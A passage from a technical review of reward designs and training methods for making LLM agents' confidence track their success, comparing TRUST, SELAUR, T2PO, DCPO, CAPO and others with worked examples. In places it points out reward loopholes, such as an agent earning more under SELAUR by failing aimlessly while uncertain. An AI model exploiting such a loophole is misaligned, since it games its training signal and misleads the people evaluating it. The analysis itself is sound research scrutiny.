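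The trained agent recognized difficult tasks sooner. In a separate check of 64 tasks, the untrained model stated a confidence of exactly 50% at the first step of every task when it always chose its most likely tokens. Training raised the pooled AUROC at the first step, before the agent had seen the result of any action, from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. Groups in which every attempt fails may explain this improvement, because they lower confidence on the task from the first step onward.

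This earlier warning could help a developer decide which tasks to hand to a person before the agent starts. But it didn't improve the choice of tasks once the agent had taken a few steps. Attempting only the half of tasks with the highest early confidence gave a success rate of 36.2% before training and 34.9% to 36.2% afterward.

Token probabilities follow a similar pattern in ordinary question answering. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, tested five open models on mathematics and science questions. Token certainty was better at identifying questions the model would probably get right than at identifying which of its answers to the same question were right. Information about difficulty appeared early in the response, while the weaker information about correctness was concentrated near the end, as it was for Li and colleagues' search agents.

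TextWorld seems to be an exception, but the evidence is weak. After training with the Brier reward and the spread term, the success rate rose from 14.6% to 26.2%. In paired comparisons, early within-task AUROC rose by 0.070 [0.010, 0.130], and by 0.265 [0.107, 0.428] at the first step.

However, the average early within-task AUROC rose only from 0.476 to 0.506 after training. Both values are close to chance, and the control with only outcome and format rewards reached 0.517. Hathidara therefore doesn't credit the calibration reward with the gain, which may partly reflect the agent writing more confidence numbers in the required format. There was no improvement when measured over whole episodes.

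### Did the outcome reward erode separation?

The ALFWorld control directly tests an outcome reward because it had no calibration term. Over all steps, its pooled AUROC showed no sign of lost separation, changing by +0.014 [−0.019, 0.054], but its within-task AUROC fell by 0.077 [−0.114, −0.045].

That fall was measured on only the eight tasks that had both successful and failed attempts before and after training. The average within-task AUROC over all tasks with mixed outcomes in each condition was 0.651 before training and 0.665 afterward.

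Step position likely explains the fall. Before training, the step number alone had a within-task AUROC of 0.750, so a change in how confidence varies over an episode can alter the result. When Hathidara compared only steps at the same position, the change was +0.013 [−0.080, 0.133]. One of the four versions with a calibration reward also lost 0.072 on the measure that doesn't adjust for position, so the loss wasn't unique to the control.

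The control doesn't show that outcome rewards are harmless either. Its success rate fell slightly, from 20.1% to 18.8%, and its mean confidence barely moved. Because the outcome reward didn't improve the agent's performance, this run can't show how confidence changes when such training works. A stronger test would need a control whose success rate rises substantially, and enough tasks with mixed outcomes to compare attempts at the same position.

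### When token entropy becomes misleading

Training on recorded episodes had a clearer effect on the model's token probabilities. The table shows how well low average token entropy predicted success before and after this training, with the trained model's stated confidence for comparison.

| Tasks | Low entropy, before | Low entropy, after | Stated confidence, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.741 | 0.660 | 0.689 |
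| TextWorld | 0.667 | 0.399 | 0.722 |
| WebShop | 0.806 | 0.430 | 0.850 |

Before training, entropy predicted success better than stated confidence did on all three sets of tasks. After training, entropy's AUROC was below 0.5 on TextWorld and WebShop, so the model tended to be more certain of its tokens in episodes that failed. On ALFWorld, entropy still predicted success, but less well.

Average entropy on ALFWorld fell from 0.145 to 0.025, but AUROC also changed, which uniform sharpening alone would not have caused. A monitor that approved low-entropy steps would have worked before training, but afterward it would have favored failing episodes on TextWorld. The same training can therefore worsen separation in one signal while improving it in another.

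These results don't show that an outcome reward caused the damage, because the training never rewarded success. The largest part of the reward was for copying recorded actions, and most of the original WebShop episodes had failed. Failed episodes may contain many repeated actions, which are easy to copy with high certainty. Hathidara doesn't report the trained model's entropy results controlling for step number and text length, so the reversal may partly reflect late steps in long, failed episodes. Training without the calibration term and then measuring entropy would show whether that term contributed to the reversal.

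## Rewards built from the agent's own token probabilities

Hathidara's agents had to learn to write a confidence number before it could be used in a reward. Token probabilities need no such training, because the model computes them for everything it writes. Zhou and colleagues used them in TRUST, a reward meant to keep an agent less certain of its wrong tool decisions than of its right ones. SELAUR gives failed episodes a higher reward when the agent was unsure. T2PO leaves the reward unchanged and uses the probabilities to decide when an agent should stop reasoning or redo a turn. Of the three papers, only the TRUST paper tests confidence separation, and the reward's printed formula does not behave as its description suggests.

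### From perplexity to a coefficient

For each decision, GRPO samples a group of attempts. TRUST sorts them into right and wrong decisions, averages the perplexity of each kind and computes a margin:

m = mean perplexity of wrong decisions − mean perplexity of right decisions

A positive margin means that the model is more certain of its right decisions. A sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, then turns the margin into a coefficient:

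c = 1 / (1 + exp(−m / 0.1))

The 0.1 is a temperature, and its small size makes c respond sharply.

| Margin m | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient c | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

Suppose a group contains two right decisions with perplexities of 1.10 and 1.20, and two wrong ones with 1.35 and 1.55. The averages are 1.15 and 1.45, so the margin is 0.30 and c is 0.95.

If no attempt in the group is right, TRUST uses 1 as the perplexity of the wrong decisions, as if the model were completely certain of them. The perplexity of the right decision must then come from the reference response. Since perplexity is never below 1, the margin can't be positive, and c is at most 0.5.

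The coefficient multiplies the decision score that Zhou and colleagues also used in their plain GRPO run, with 3 points for the right action, 2 for a near miss and 1 for anything else. TRUST therefore keeps that run's partial credit for made-up answers. Mixing up a question to the user with an admission of inability is a near miss too. The full reward is

reward = format score + answer score + c × decision score

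The format score measures whether the response has the required structure and whether the action the agent names matches what it then does. The answer score measures agreement with the reference response. When c is 0.95, the three possible decisions are worth 2.86, 1.91 and 0.95 points. When c is 0.27, they are worth 0.81, 0.54 and 0.27.

### Results on single decisions

The table compares TRUST with the untrained Qwen3-4B-Thinking and the plain GRPO run, which used the same reward with c fixed at 1. All figures are percentages except the ToolSandbox score, which is out of 100.

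| Measure | Untrained | Plain GRPO | TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| When2Call accuracy | 69.4 | 72.5 | 80.8 |
| Tool calls when there are no tools | 41.47 | 5.73 | 17.83 |
| False direct answers | 17.11 | 24.76 | 5.07 |
| Overlap of perplexities | 34.50 | 70.21 | 35.29 |
| BFCL-V4, overall | 38.6 | 39.0 | 48.0 |
| BFCL-V4, multi-turn | 52.0 | 22.8 | 49.6 |
| ToolSandbox | 52.9 | 39.4 | 56.4 |

TRUST is about as accurate on When2Call as Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 80.5%. The overlap in confidence between right and wrong decisions barely changed during training, so TRUST preserved the model's existing separation but did not increase it.

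TRUST's agent called a nonexistent tool on 46 of the 258 questions that come without tools, about three times as often as the agent trained with plain GRPO, but it made up answers only a fifth as often. Which agent is better depends on the application, because a made-up answer misleads the user, while an unsupported call can put invented data into a booking system or a database.

Zhou and colleagues add the two error rates and get 22.9 for TRUST and 30.5 for plain GRPO. SAGE-Agent, which involves no training, had the lowest total in their comparison of 4-billion-parameter models, at 8.9. It estimates whether a clarifying question is worth asking before each call, and it made no unsupported calls. Its accuracy was 73.4%, lower than TRUST's.

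*Structured Uncertainty Guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025), which introduced SAGE-Agent, also used uncertainty in training before TRUST. Its version of GRPO, which weights rewards by uncertainty, raised When2Call accuracy from 36.5% to 65.2% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 36.7% to 62.9% for a 7-billion-parameter one. TRUST's evaluation includes only the version of SAGE-Agent without this training, so it is unclear which reward works better on the same model.

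Most of TRUST's gain on BFCL-V4 comes from basic single-turn function calls, where it scored 89.2% and the untrained model scored 38.0%. Plain GRPO reached 86.3% on the same tests, so this part of the gain has little to do with uncertainty. On multi-turn conversations, TRUST avoided the collapse that plain GRPO caused but still ended slightly below the untrained model. It did better than the untrained model when a parameter was missing (45.5% vs. 35.0%) and much worse in long conversations (34.5% vs. 51.0%).

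Zhou and colleagues conclude that training on single decisions improves performance in complex multi-turn interactions. The ToolSandbox result, a gain of 3.5 points over the untrained model, gives this some support, but the BFCL result does not.

### Every attempt in a group gets the same coefficient

Zhou and colleagues describe the uncertainty term as a repulsive force that pushes wrong decisions toward higher perplexity and right ones toward lower perplexity. As printed, the formula can't do this directly, because the margin is an average over the group, so c is the same for every attempt in it.

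If the decision score were the whole reward, GRPO would cancel c. Suppose four attempts have decision scores of 3, 3, 2 and 1. Multiplying every score by c also multiplies their mean and standard deviation by c, so c cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. The advantages are +0.90, +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51 whether c is 0.27 or 0.95.

The coefficient therefore matters only because it changes how much the decision counts relative to the format and the answer. The next table shows this for a group of four attempts with equal format scores. The paper doesn't give the score for a correct answer, so the table uses an assumed value of 1 point.

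| Attempt | Reward | Advantage, c = 0.27 | Advantage, c = 0.5 | Advantage, c = 0.95 | Advantage, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right action, right content | 1 + 3c | +1.64 | +1.52 | +1.35 | +1.34 |
| Right action, wrong content | 3c | −0.08 | +0.17 | +0.43 | +0.45 |
| Near miss | 2c | −0.55 | −0.51 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Other wrong action | c | −1.01 | −1.18 | −1.33 | −1.34 |

A low coefficient means that the model is at least as certain of its wrong decisions as of its right ones. TRUST is meant to correct this, yet it gives the decision less weight when the coefficient is low. The penalty for the worst action shrinks from −1.33 to −1.01, and an attempt that chooses the right tool but fills in a wrong argument goes from being mildly encouraged to slightly discouraged.

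Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation would not help, because the coefficient would then directly scale the decision's share of each advantage, and groups with a bad margin would produce smaller updates.

A larger margin would increase the agent's average reward. But GRPO compares attempts only within a group, and all attempts in a group share the same margin, so this increase doesn't affect their advantages. Hesitant and confident wrong attempts receive the same reward if they choose the same action and match in format and content.

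Unlike the printed formula, a reward that computed c separately for each attempt could score a low-confidence mistake above a high-confidence one. The paper's code would show whether the experiments used the printed formula or something closer to this per-attempt version.

Differences in how freely actions can be worded may also skew the margin. A tool call consists largely of fixed syntax and values copied from the conversation, while a question to the user can be worded in many ways. A question may therefore have higher perplexity even when the agent is equally sure that it should ask, so c would tend to be low in situations where asking is right. Using only the probability of the action's name would avoid this, but Yaldiz and colleagues found that a model nearly always gives such decision tokens a probability close to 1 once it has reasoned.

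### What the ablations can and cannot separate

Zhou and colleagues ran an ablation, training the 4-billion-parameter model with each term of the reward removed in turn to see how much that term contributed.

| Reward | When2Call accuracy | Calls without tools | False direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full TRUST | 80.83% | 17.83% | 5.07% |
| Without the answer score | 78.97% | 38.37% | 2.63% |
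| Without the format score | 75.90% | 24.03% | 1.86% |
| With c fixed at 1 | 72.46% | 5.73% | 24.76% |

Fixing c at 1 reduced accuracy the most, and Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the uncertainty term is essential. However, the run without the answer score is evidence against this. The format score is the only other term in that run, so c cancels whenever all four attempts in a group have the same format score. The uncertainty term therefore had little effect, yet accuracy was still within two points of the run with the full reward.

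The balance between the terms doesn't neatly explain the results either, because accuracy falls and then rises as the answer score gains weight. Accuracy reached 79.0% with no weight on the answer score, 72.5% when the answer and decision scores had the same nominal weight, and 80.8% with the full reward, which gives the answer score relatively more weight.

Chance may explain part of this pattern, since the paper reports no repeated runs. The training also used small groups (few attempts per question) and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the rate in the paper's training on whole conversations. Both tend to make results vary from run to run.

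Fixing c at 1 cuts the link to perplexity, but it also raises the weight of the decision score, because the real coefficient is always below 1. A run with c fixed at 0.5, its value when the margin is zero, would help separate these effects. If that run matched TRUST, the benefit would come from giving the decision score less weight, and the perplexities would be unnecessary. If it did as badly as the run with c at 1, the variation in c must matter.

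The average value of c during TRUST's own training would be an even better constant. Another useful control would be to compute the coefficients as usual and then shuffle them between groups. This would keep the same mix of weights but break their connection to the agent's certainty.

### Two labeled turns in a whole conversation

Zhou and colleagues also applied TRUST to complete conversations by adding it to CM2, Zhang and colleagues' checklist reward. CM2 needs no working tools during training. When an agent's call exactly matches one in the recorded conversation, the software replays the recorded result, and otherwise a language model generates a plausible one. This let Zhang and colleagues train with more than 5,000 tools. The user's messages also come from the recording, so an episode ends early if the agent fails a checklist item that the next message depends on.

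In its original tests, CM2 raised an 8-billion-parameter model's ToolSandbox score from 56.2 after supervised training to 68.2, and its score on BFCL's multi-turn conversations from 19.4% to 36.5%. On both tests, the trained model beat the 30-billion-parameter model that had judged its checklists.

A checklist covers many aspects of a turn, and TRUST adds labels that concern only the choice of action. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reads each recorded conversation and picks at most two turns where the choice matters. It gives each turn one right action and a reference response. To keep tool calls from dominating the labels, its instructions include a running count of each action and a request to prefer the rarer ones when several turns are equally useful. After filtering for balance, about 4,000 of the 8,000 conversations remained. The combined reward drops the format score:

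reward = checklist reward + the sum over labeled turns of (answer score + c × decision score)

Unless the code rescales the terms in this sum, a few labels outweigh everything else in the conversation. The checklist reward lies between 0 and 1, while the decision part of one labeled turn ranges from c to 3c. With two labeled turns and c at 0.5, two right decisions earn 2 points more than two bad ones, which is twice the full range of the checklist reward. Fixing c at 1 doubles the difference to 4 points.

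With two labeled turns, c no longer cancels, because each turn has its own coefficient. Suppose c is 0.95 at one turn and 0.27 at another. An agent that gets only the 0.95 turn right earns 3.13 points for its decisions, if its mistake at the other turn is not a near miss. An agent that gets only the 0.27 turn right earns 1.76. So training puts most weight on the turn where the agent's confidence already favors the right decision.

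The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. Every version starts from the same supervised training.

| Measure | Supervised only | With CM2 | With TRUST, c = 1 | With TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When2Call accuracy | 19.2% | 43.8% | 31.4% | 62.3% |
| Calls without tools | 16.4% | 75.4% | 65.5% | 49.9% |
| False direct answers | 63.1% | 9.3% | 27.1% | 8.4% |
| BFCL-V4, multi-turn | 19.1% | 22.5% | 17.4% | 29.9% |
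| BFCL-V4, web search and memory | 10.9% | 22.0% | 28.2% | 28.8% |
| ToolSandbox, overall | 50.4 | 61.2 | 56.8 | 68.3 |
| ToolSandbox, insufficient information | 95.7 | 55.6 | 96.0 | 90.7 |

TRUST beat CM2 on every measure, though its agent still called a tool on half the questions where no tool was available. Compared with fixing c at 1, the coefficient seemed to make a large difference on When2Call, multi-turn conversations and ToolSandbox overall. It made almost no difference on web search and memory, although Zhou and colleagues single out these tasks as benefiting most from the full reward.

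They also highlight the rise from 55.6 to 90.7 on scenarios with insufficient information. But the model scored 95.7 on these scenarios before any reinforcement learning, and 96.0 when trained with c fixed at 1. CM2 training had damaged this skill, while training with the action labels preserved it whether or not the reward included uncertainty.

The CM2 baseline in this table is also weaker than the original. After supervised training, the models in the two papers scored almost the same on BFCL's multi-turn conversations, but CM2 then reached 36.5% in Zhang and colleagues' paper and only 22.5% here. TRUST scored 29.9%, between the two CM2 results.

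The amount of training probably explains much of the gap. Zhang and colleagues trained CM2 with groups of 48 attempts on 64 GPUs for 680 hours, while TRUST's run used groups of 16 and 400 GPU-hours. On ToolSandbox, the original CM2 and TRUST have nearly equal scores. TRUST's may be the better result, since the supervised model scored about six points lower in the TRUST paper's version of the test. The experiments therefore support adding action labels when the training budget is small, but they don't show that TRUST beats CM2 trained with its original budget. They also don't show whether the combined reward preserves separation in conversations, because the TRUST paper reports the overlap of perplexities only for training on single decisions.

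### Paying failed episodes for hesitation

*SELAUR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead addresses groups in which every attempt fails, where the agent learns nothing from a plain outcome reward. It gives each failed episode some reward, which increases with the agent's uncertainty.

The method measures uncertainty at each token in three ways. Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, s is a scaling constant and σ is the sigmoid function:

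- Entropy: the token entropy divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which puts it between 0 and 1.
- Least confidence: 1 − p₁
- Margin: σ((1 − (p₁ − p₂)) / s)

A weighted sum combines them. This table shows the values for a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, with s = 1 and equal weights.

| Top two probabilities | Entropy | Least confidence | Margin | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
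| 90% and 10% | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.43 |

Entropy contributes very little, because splitting probability evenly between two tokens produces far less entropy than spreading it evenly across 152,000. The margin measure never falls below 0.5, so a failed episode earns some reward even if the agent was certain of every token.

The uncertainty of a step, uₜ, is the average over its tokens. For an episode of T steps, SELAUR then computes

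U = Σ λ^(T−t) uₜ / Σ λ^(T−t)

where λ is at most 1, and smaller values give more weight to late steps. If three steps have uncertainties of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 and λ is 0.5, U is 0.31, compared with a plain average of 0.27. A successful episode keeps its normal reward. A failed one earns U, and each of its steps earns 0.95 times that step's normalized uncertainty, which keeps the reward for failing below the reward for success.

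Unlike TRUST's coefficient, this bonus differs between attempts, so subtracting the group's mean in GRPO does not cancel it. Suppose four attempts all fail, with U at 0.20, 0.22, 0.25 and 0.33. If GRPO uses SELAUR's episode reward and divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are −1.01, −0.61, 0 and +1.62, so training strongly reinforces the failed attempt with the highest uncertainty.

The bonus favors words and actions that lead to situations where the agent is unsure what to write next. At any given point in the text, entropy and the two top probabilities are the same whichever token the model then draws, so the bonus can't favor an unlikely token because of the uncertainty at that point. The situations it favors may be promising ones that the agent hasn't explored, or the agent may be lost.

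The reward also has a loophole like the one Tan and colleagues found in rewards for stated confidence. Suppose success earns 1, and an honest attempt succeeds 10% of the time and has a U of 0.2 when it fails. Its average reward is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. An agent that acts aimlessly and always fails, with a U of 0.43, earns more.

The agents do not seem to have exploited this, since success rates did not collapse in the experiments. *SELAUR* reports results for two Qwen2.5 models on WebShop and ALFWorld. GiGPO, the strongest baseline, is a variant of GRPO that also compares individual steps taken from the same state.

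| Model and task | GRPO | GiGPO | SELAUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, WebShop | 67.2% | 67.6% | 76.6% |
| 1.5B, ALFWorld | 68.0% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| 7B, WebShop | 75.8% | 79.3% | 79.7% |
| 7B, ALFWorld | 75.0% | 94.5% | 96.9% |

SELAUR had the highest success rate in all four cases, but three of its leads over GiGPO are tiny. The percentages are consistent with tests of 128 episodes on ALFWorld and 256 on WebShop. If the tests were that size, SELAUR led by one episode on ALFWorld with the small model, three on ALFWorld with the large model, and one on WebShop with the large model. Only the small model's lead on WebShop, about 23 episodes, is too large to dismiss as chance.

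The variants that the paper rejects cast doubt on the explanation for that gain. One penalizes uncertainty by making the reward for failed episodes negative. With the small model, it reached 75.4% on WebShop, only about three episodes behind SELAUR, and 85.2% on ALFWorld, below GiGPO. Another gives failed episodes no reward and multiplies the reward for a success by exp(−u), so that more uncertain successes receive a smaller reward. It reached 70.3% on WebShop and 87.5% on ALFWorld.

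On WebShop, penalizing uncertainty worked almost as well as rewarding it. If encouraging uncertain exploration caused the improvement, the penalty should have hurt performance. The benefit may instead come from giving failed groups any learning signal at all, or from a lucky run.

The results for different uncertainty measures also appear very noisy. On WebShop, entropy alone reached 72.7%, adding least confidence lowered this to 69.5%, and adding the margin as well raised it to 76.6%. The margin alone reached 63.3%, which was worse than using no uncertainty measure. Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell whether the three measures complement one another.

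*SELAUR* does not test calibration or separation. It reports that token entropy stayed higher late in training than with the other variants, but entropy can be higher in successful and failed episodes alike, which would not separate them. The reward encourages uncertainty in failed episodes and neither encourages nor discourages it in successful ones, so it could plausibly widen the gap in uncertainty between the two. Comparing how well U distinguishes successful from failed episodes, measured by AUROC, before and after training would show whether it does.

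### Uncertainty as a control on exploration

Token probabilities can also shape training without entering the reward. *ResT*, a method for training tool-use models, weights each token's effect on the update based on the token's entropy, and gives reasoning tokens more weight as training proceeds. It improved on earlier methods by up to 8.76% on two tool-use benchmarks, BFCL and API-Bank.

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *T2PO*, use uncertainty to control what the agent generates during training. They attribute many training collapses to hesitation, by which they mean long reasoning that no longer changes the model's predictions, and turn after turn of similar, unproductive actions. Their signal combines two quantities, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

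M = α × entropy + (1 − α) × (1 − confidence)

Confidence here is the average negative log-probability of the few most likely tokens. It is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the others then have very little.

T2PO applies the signal within each turn and between turns. While the agent reasons, T2PO tracks how much M changes from token to token. Once the average change over a sliding window falls below a threshold, T2PO inserts the marker that ends the reasoning and starts the action. After each turn, it compares the turn's typical M with that of the previous turn. If the two are nearly equal, it discards the new turn and samples another from the same state, up to a fixed number of tries.

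Both rules respond to changes in uncertainty, not its level. A steadily confident agent triggers them just as a steadily confused one does, so the software may also discard a sound routine step.

The reward is still a conventional outcome reward with a penalty for faulty formatting, so the agent has no direct incentive to appear certain or uncertain. This avoids SELAUR's loophole. The table gives success rates for Qwen3 models, with the average and spread over three random seeds. The third results column adds *DAPO*'s method of discarding groups in which every attempt has the same outcome.

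| Model and task | GRPO | GiGPO | GiGPO with *DAPO* sampling | T2PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, WebShop | 68.6 ± 4.1% | 73.8 ± 3.0% | 74.0 ± 8.2% | 81.6 ± 0.4% |
| 4B, ALFWorld | 77.4 ± 0.6% | 80.5 ± 2.4% | 80.9 ± 1.4% | 90.2 ± 1.4% |
| 8B, WebShop | 69.5 ± 8.0% | 77.9 ± 4.9% | 78.4 ± 5.1% | 82.4 ± 0.6% |
| 8B, ALFWorld | 80.7 ± 6.4% | 85.2 ± 4.8% | 89.1 ± 4.8% | 92.4 ± 1.4% |

These results are stronger than SELAUR's, because each run was repeated and most of the gains are larger. T2PO's results on WebShop also varied much less between seeds than the other methods' did. The gain was smaller on seven sets of search questions, where the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 47.1% with T2PO and 45.4% with GiGPO.

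The two rules seem to help only when used together. On WebShop, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 73.3% without the cutoff on reasoning and 63.7% without the resampling of turns. Both results are below the 73.8% of GiGPO, which uses neither rule.

A simpler control, which gave the same model a fixed limit on reasoning length, reached 79.2%, about two thirds of the improvement from GiGPO to T2PO. Much of the benefit may therefore come from shortening the reasoning, regardless of the agent's uncertainty. *T2PO* also doesn't test whether its signal distinguishes right actions from wrong ones, so the higher success rates are evidence of better exploration, not better confidence.

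## Handling uncertainty outside the task reward

T2PO's reward covered only outcomes and format, and its agents still improved. Ma and colleagues argue more generally for keeping confidence out of the reward for correctness. They say the two goals conflict, so each needs its own training signal.

### The case against a shared reward

RLCR subtracts a Brier penalty from a reward for correctness, and GRPO then gives every token of an attempt the same advantage. A badly chosen confidence number therefore changes how strongly training reinforces the reasoning that came before it. The table shows this for a group of four attempts, with advantages not divided by the standard deviation.

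| Attempt | RLCR reward | Advantage, RLCR | Advantage, correctness alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 95% confident | 1.00 | +0.93 | +0.50 |
| Right, 10% confident | 0.19 | +0.12 | +0.50 |
| Wrong, 10% confident | −0.01 | −0.08 | −0.50 |
| Wrong, 95% confident | −0.90 | −0.97 | −0.50 |

The second attempt may have reasoned as well as the first, but its reasoning gets only about an eighth as much weight in training. In this example the effect is noise rather than bias, because the two right attempts still average +0.53 and the two wrong ones −0.53.

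Ma and colleagues also claim a systematic conflict. They compare the direction that raises accuracy with the direction that lowers calibration error, and find that their inner product is

−(∂ℓ/∂c) × Cov(R, φ)

Here ℓ is the calibration loss, c is the model's average confidence, R is the correctness of a response, and φ is the model's confidence in that response. In an overconfident model, raising c raises the loss, so the first factor is negative. If correct responses tend to have higher confidence, the covariance is positive and the two directions oppose each other. This conflict gets stronger as the model's confidence better separates correct responses from incorrect ones.

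The conflict concerns average confidence, which a model can lower in two ways. It can give fewer of its confident responses, which reduces accuracy because most of them are right, or it can give the same responses and state lower confidence in them, which leaves accuracy unchanged.

### Two signals for two parts of the response

Ma and colleagues' method, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), aims for the second. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The reasoning and answer tokens get an advantage based only on whether the answer was right. The confidence tokens get a separate advantage, based on the reward

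−|confidence − target|, where target = λ × (share of the group that was right) + (1 − λ) × (1 if this attempt was right, 0 if not)

The group's success rate is a less noisy estimate of a question's difficulty than a single result, while the model learns from each attempt's own result which of its answers deserve more confidence.

The paper's theorem on honest confidence assumes a proper scoring rule, but the absolute difference isn't one. Suppose 70% of attempts are right, λ is 0.5, and the model can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones. The target is then 0.85 for a right attempt and 0.35 for a wrong one. The average absolute error is smallest at 0.85, so the model is rewarded most for overstating its confidence. Squaring the difference would make 0.70 the best answer.

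The method did well anyway. The table gives averages over five sets of mathematics problems and three sets of programming tasks for Qwen3-8B with thinking mode off. For mathematics, the GRPO row uses token probabilities as confidence.

| Training | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, programming | ECE, programming | AUROC, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 51.4% | 0.287 | 0.77 |
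| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 | 48.2% | 0.186 | 0.84 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 | 51.5% | 0.175 | 0.85 |

DCPO's calibration was only slightly better than RLCR's, but it kept GRPO's accuracy. It also separated right from wrong answers better in mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.91 on AIME 2024 and 0.95 on AIME 2025, compared with 0.82 and 0.62 for RLCR. The AIME sets are small, and part of this separation comes from recognizing hard questions. A version whose only target was the group's success rate, which is the same for every attempt at a question, still reached 0.85 and 0.84.

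### The reply

A shared reward need not lower accuracy this much. RLCR lowered it by only one or two points in experiments by Damani and colleagues and by Tan and colleagues, who left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also leaves it out when training on a Brier reward, to avoid unstable updates. Ma and colleagues define GRPO with the division and report that RLCR's confidences collapsed toward the ends of the scale. If their RLCR runs used the division, it could explain both the collapse and some of the lost accuracy.

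The DCPO ablations are also mixed. Merging DCPO's two signals lowered mathematics accuracy to 57.3% and doubled ECE to 0.258. But RLCR also merges the signals and its ECE was 0.139, so merging can't fully explain the increase. Removing the group's success rate from the confidence target lowered accuracy by two points, although the answer tokens never receive the confidence reward. Either the confidence reward still affects the answers through the shared weights, or differences of this size are noise.

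Using separate signals doesn't guarantee confidence separation either. Damani and colleagues added calibration separately, after outcome training, and got an AUROC of only 0.53. Ma and colleagues trained both parts together, which may matter.

One clear advantage of separation is that credit for a well-chosen confidence never reaches the answer tokens, so the agent gains nothing by answering wrongly on purpose. But the split is harder to make in a tool-use agent, because a second search can both improve the answer and settle how sure the agent should be.

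### Training the decision token directly

Yaldiz and colleagues go further and train confidence without any reward. They reason that plain outcome training can only select among the confidence values a model already produces, and nearly all of those were close to 1.

This explanation of why the decision token stays overconfident is good but incomplete. Even if half the attempts had shown moderate confidence, a right-or-wrong reward would have given them no more credit than the others. The argument also doesn't apply to stated confidence, because a model can write any number from 0 to 100, and a reward such as RLCR can then favor numbers that match its accuracy.

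Their algorithm sets GRPO's advantage to zero on the decision token and adds a supervised loss there. The target is a probability of 1 for the chosen option if the decision was right, and an even split among all the options if it was wrong. The gradient passes through the probability itself, so the method can lower a confidence of 0.99 without first sampling a lower one. The target for wrong decisions is no lower than an even split because a lower probability would make another option the most likely, and the decision would then contradict the reasoning.

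These targets don't quite produce calibrated confidence. If reasoning of a certain kind leads to the right decision with probability p, and there are K options, the average target for the chosen option is

p + (1 − p) / K

With two options and p = 0.7, the loss is lowest at a confidence of 85%, which is 15 points above p. This excess shrinks as the number of options grows. Because the formula rises with p, it preserves the order of the confidences, and a developer could undo the excess by rescaling. On the two-option moderation set used for training, where accuracy was about 89%, the formula implies an average excess of about 5.6 points. The measured ECE was 7 to 9 points.

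Over the 12 combinations of model and test, the new algorithm averaged 86.3% accuracy, about the same as plain GRPO, and its average ECE was 8.5 points, compared with GRPO's 13.3. Its ECE was lower than GRPO's in every case, though in one its accuracy was 2.7 points lower. Supervised training had the lowest average ECE. The paper reports no AUROC, so the improvement may be in calibration alone. None of the tasks involved tools, but the method would suit an agent's choice among answering, calling a tool, asking and declining if each training example were labeled with the right action.

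### Weighting attempts by how badly they are ranked

Wang and colleagues keep a single signal and change how GRPO turns rewards into advantages. Their analysis showed that GRPO increases the average gap in log-probability between right and wrong answers, even where the gap is already wide. Their alternative, calibration-aware policy optimization (CAPO), gives each pair of a right and a wrong attempt the weight

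1 / (1 + exp(gap / τ))

where the gap is the right attempt's average log-probability minus the wrong one's, and τ is a temperature. The weight is close to 0 when the right attempt is far ahead, 0.5 when the two are level, and close to 1 when the wrong attempt is far ahead. A right attempt's advantage is the sum of the weights of its pairs, and a wrong attempt's is minus that sum. The table works this out for τ = 0.5, the value used for the 7-billion-parameter model.

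| Attempt | Perplexity | Advantage, GRPO without the division | Advantage, CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.22 | +0.50 | +0.65 |
| Wrong | 1.35 | −0.50 | −1.10 |
| Right | 1.82 | +0.50 | +1.00 |
| Wrong | 2.46 | −0.50 | −0.55 |

Confident mistakes and hesitant correct answers get the largest updates. TRUST cannot weight individual attempts this way because its coefficient applies to the whole group. Correctness alone still decides the sign of each advantage, so hesitation never gives a failed attempt a positive advantage.

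CAPO also drops some attempts based on their perplexity under the original model. It drops right answers with high perplexity because they are probably lucky guesses, and wrong answers with low perplexity because they are probably near-misses. Without this filter, the model's entropy rose during training and accuracy stalled. But dropping low-perplexity wrong answers also removes mistakes that the original model would have made confidently, which are the ones an uncertainty-aware method most needs to correct.

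On six sets of mathematics problems, CAPO roughly matched or beat GRPO's accuracy while improving AUROC within questions. The better separation also helped a selection procedure that used the model's confidence to choose among several answers to AIME problems. With this procedure, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 38.3% with CAPO and 33.3% with GRPO, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model also gained five points with CAPO. CAPO is the best counterexample to the claim that confidence and correctness need separate signals, although it too has not been tested with tools.

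### Reflecting only when confidence is low

Developers can use a model's uncertainty without retraining it. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method, AUQ, that works entirely through prompts. At each step, the agent writes an action, a confidence from 0 to 1 and a short explanation of its uncertainty. The software keeps the confidence and explanation in the history, which may make later steps more cautious.

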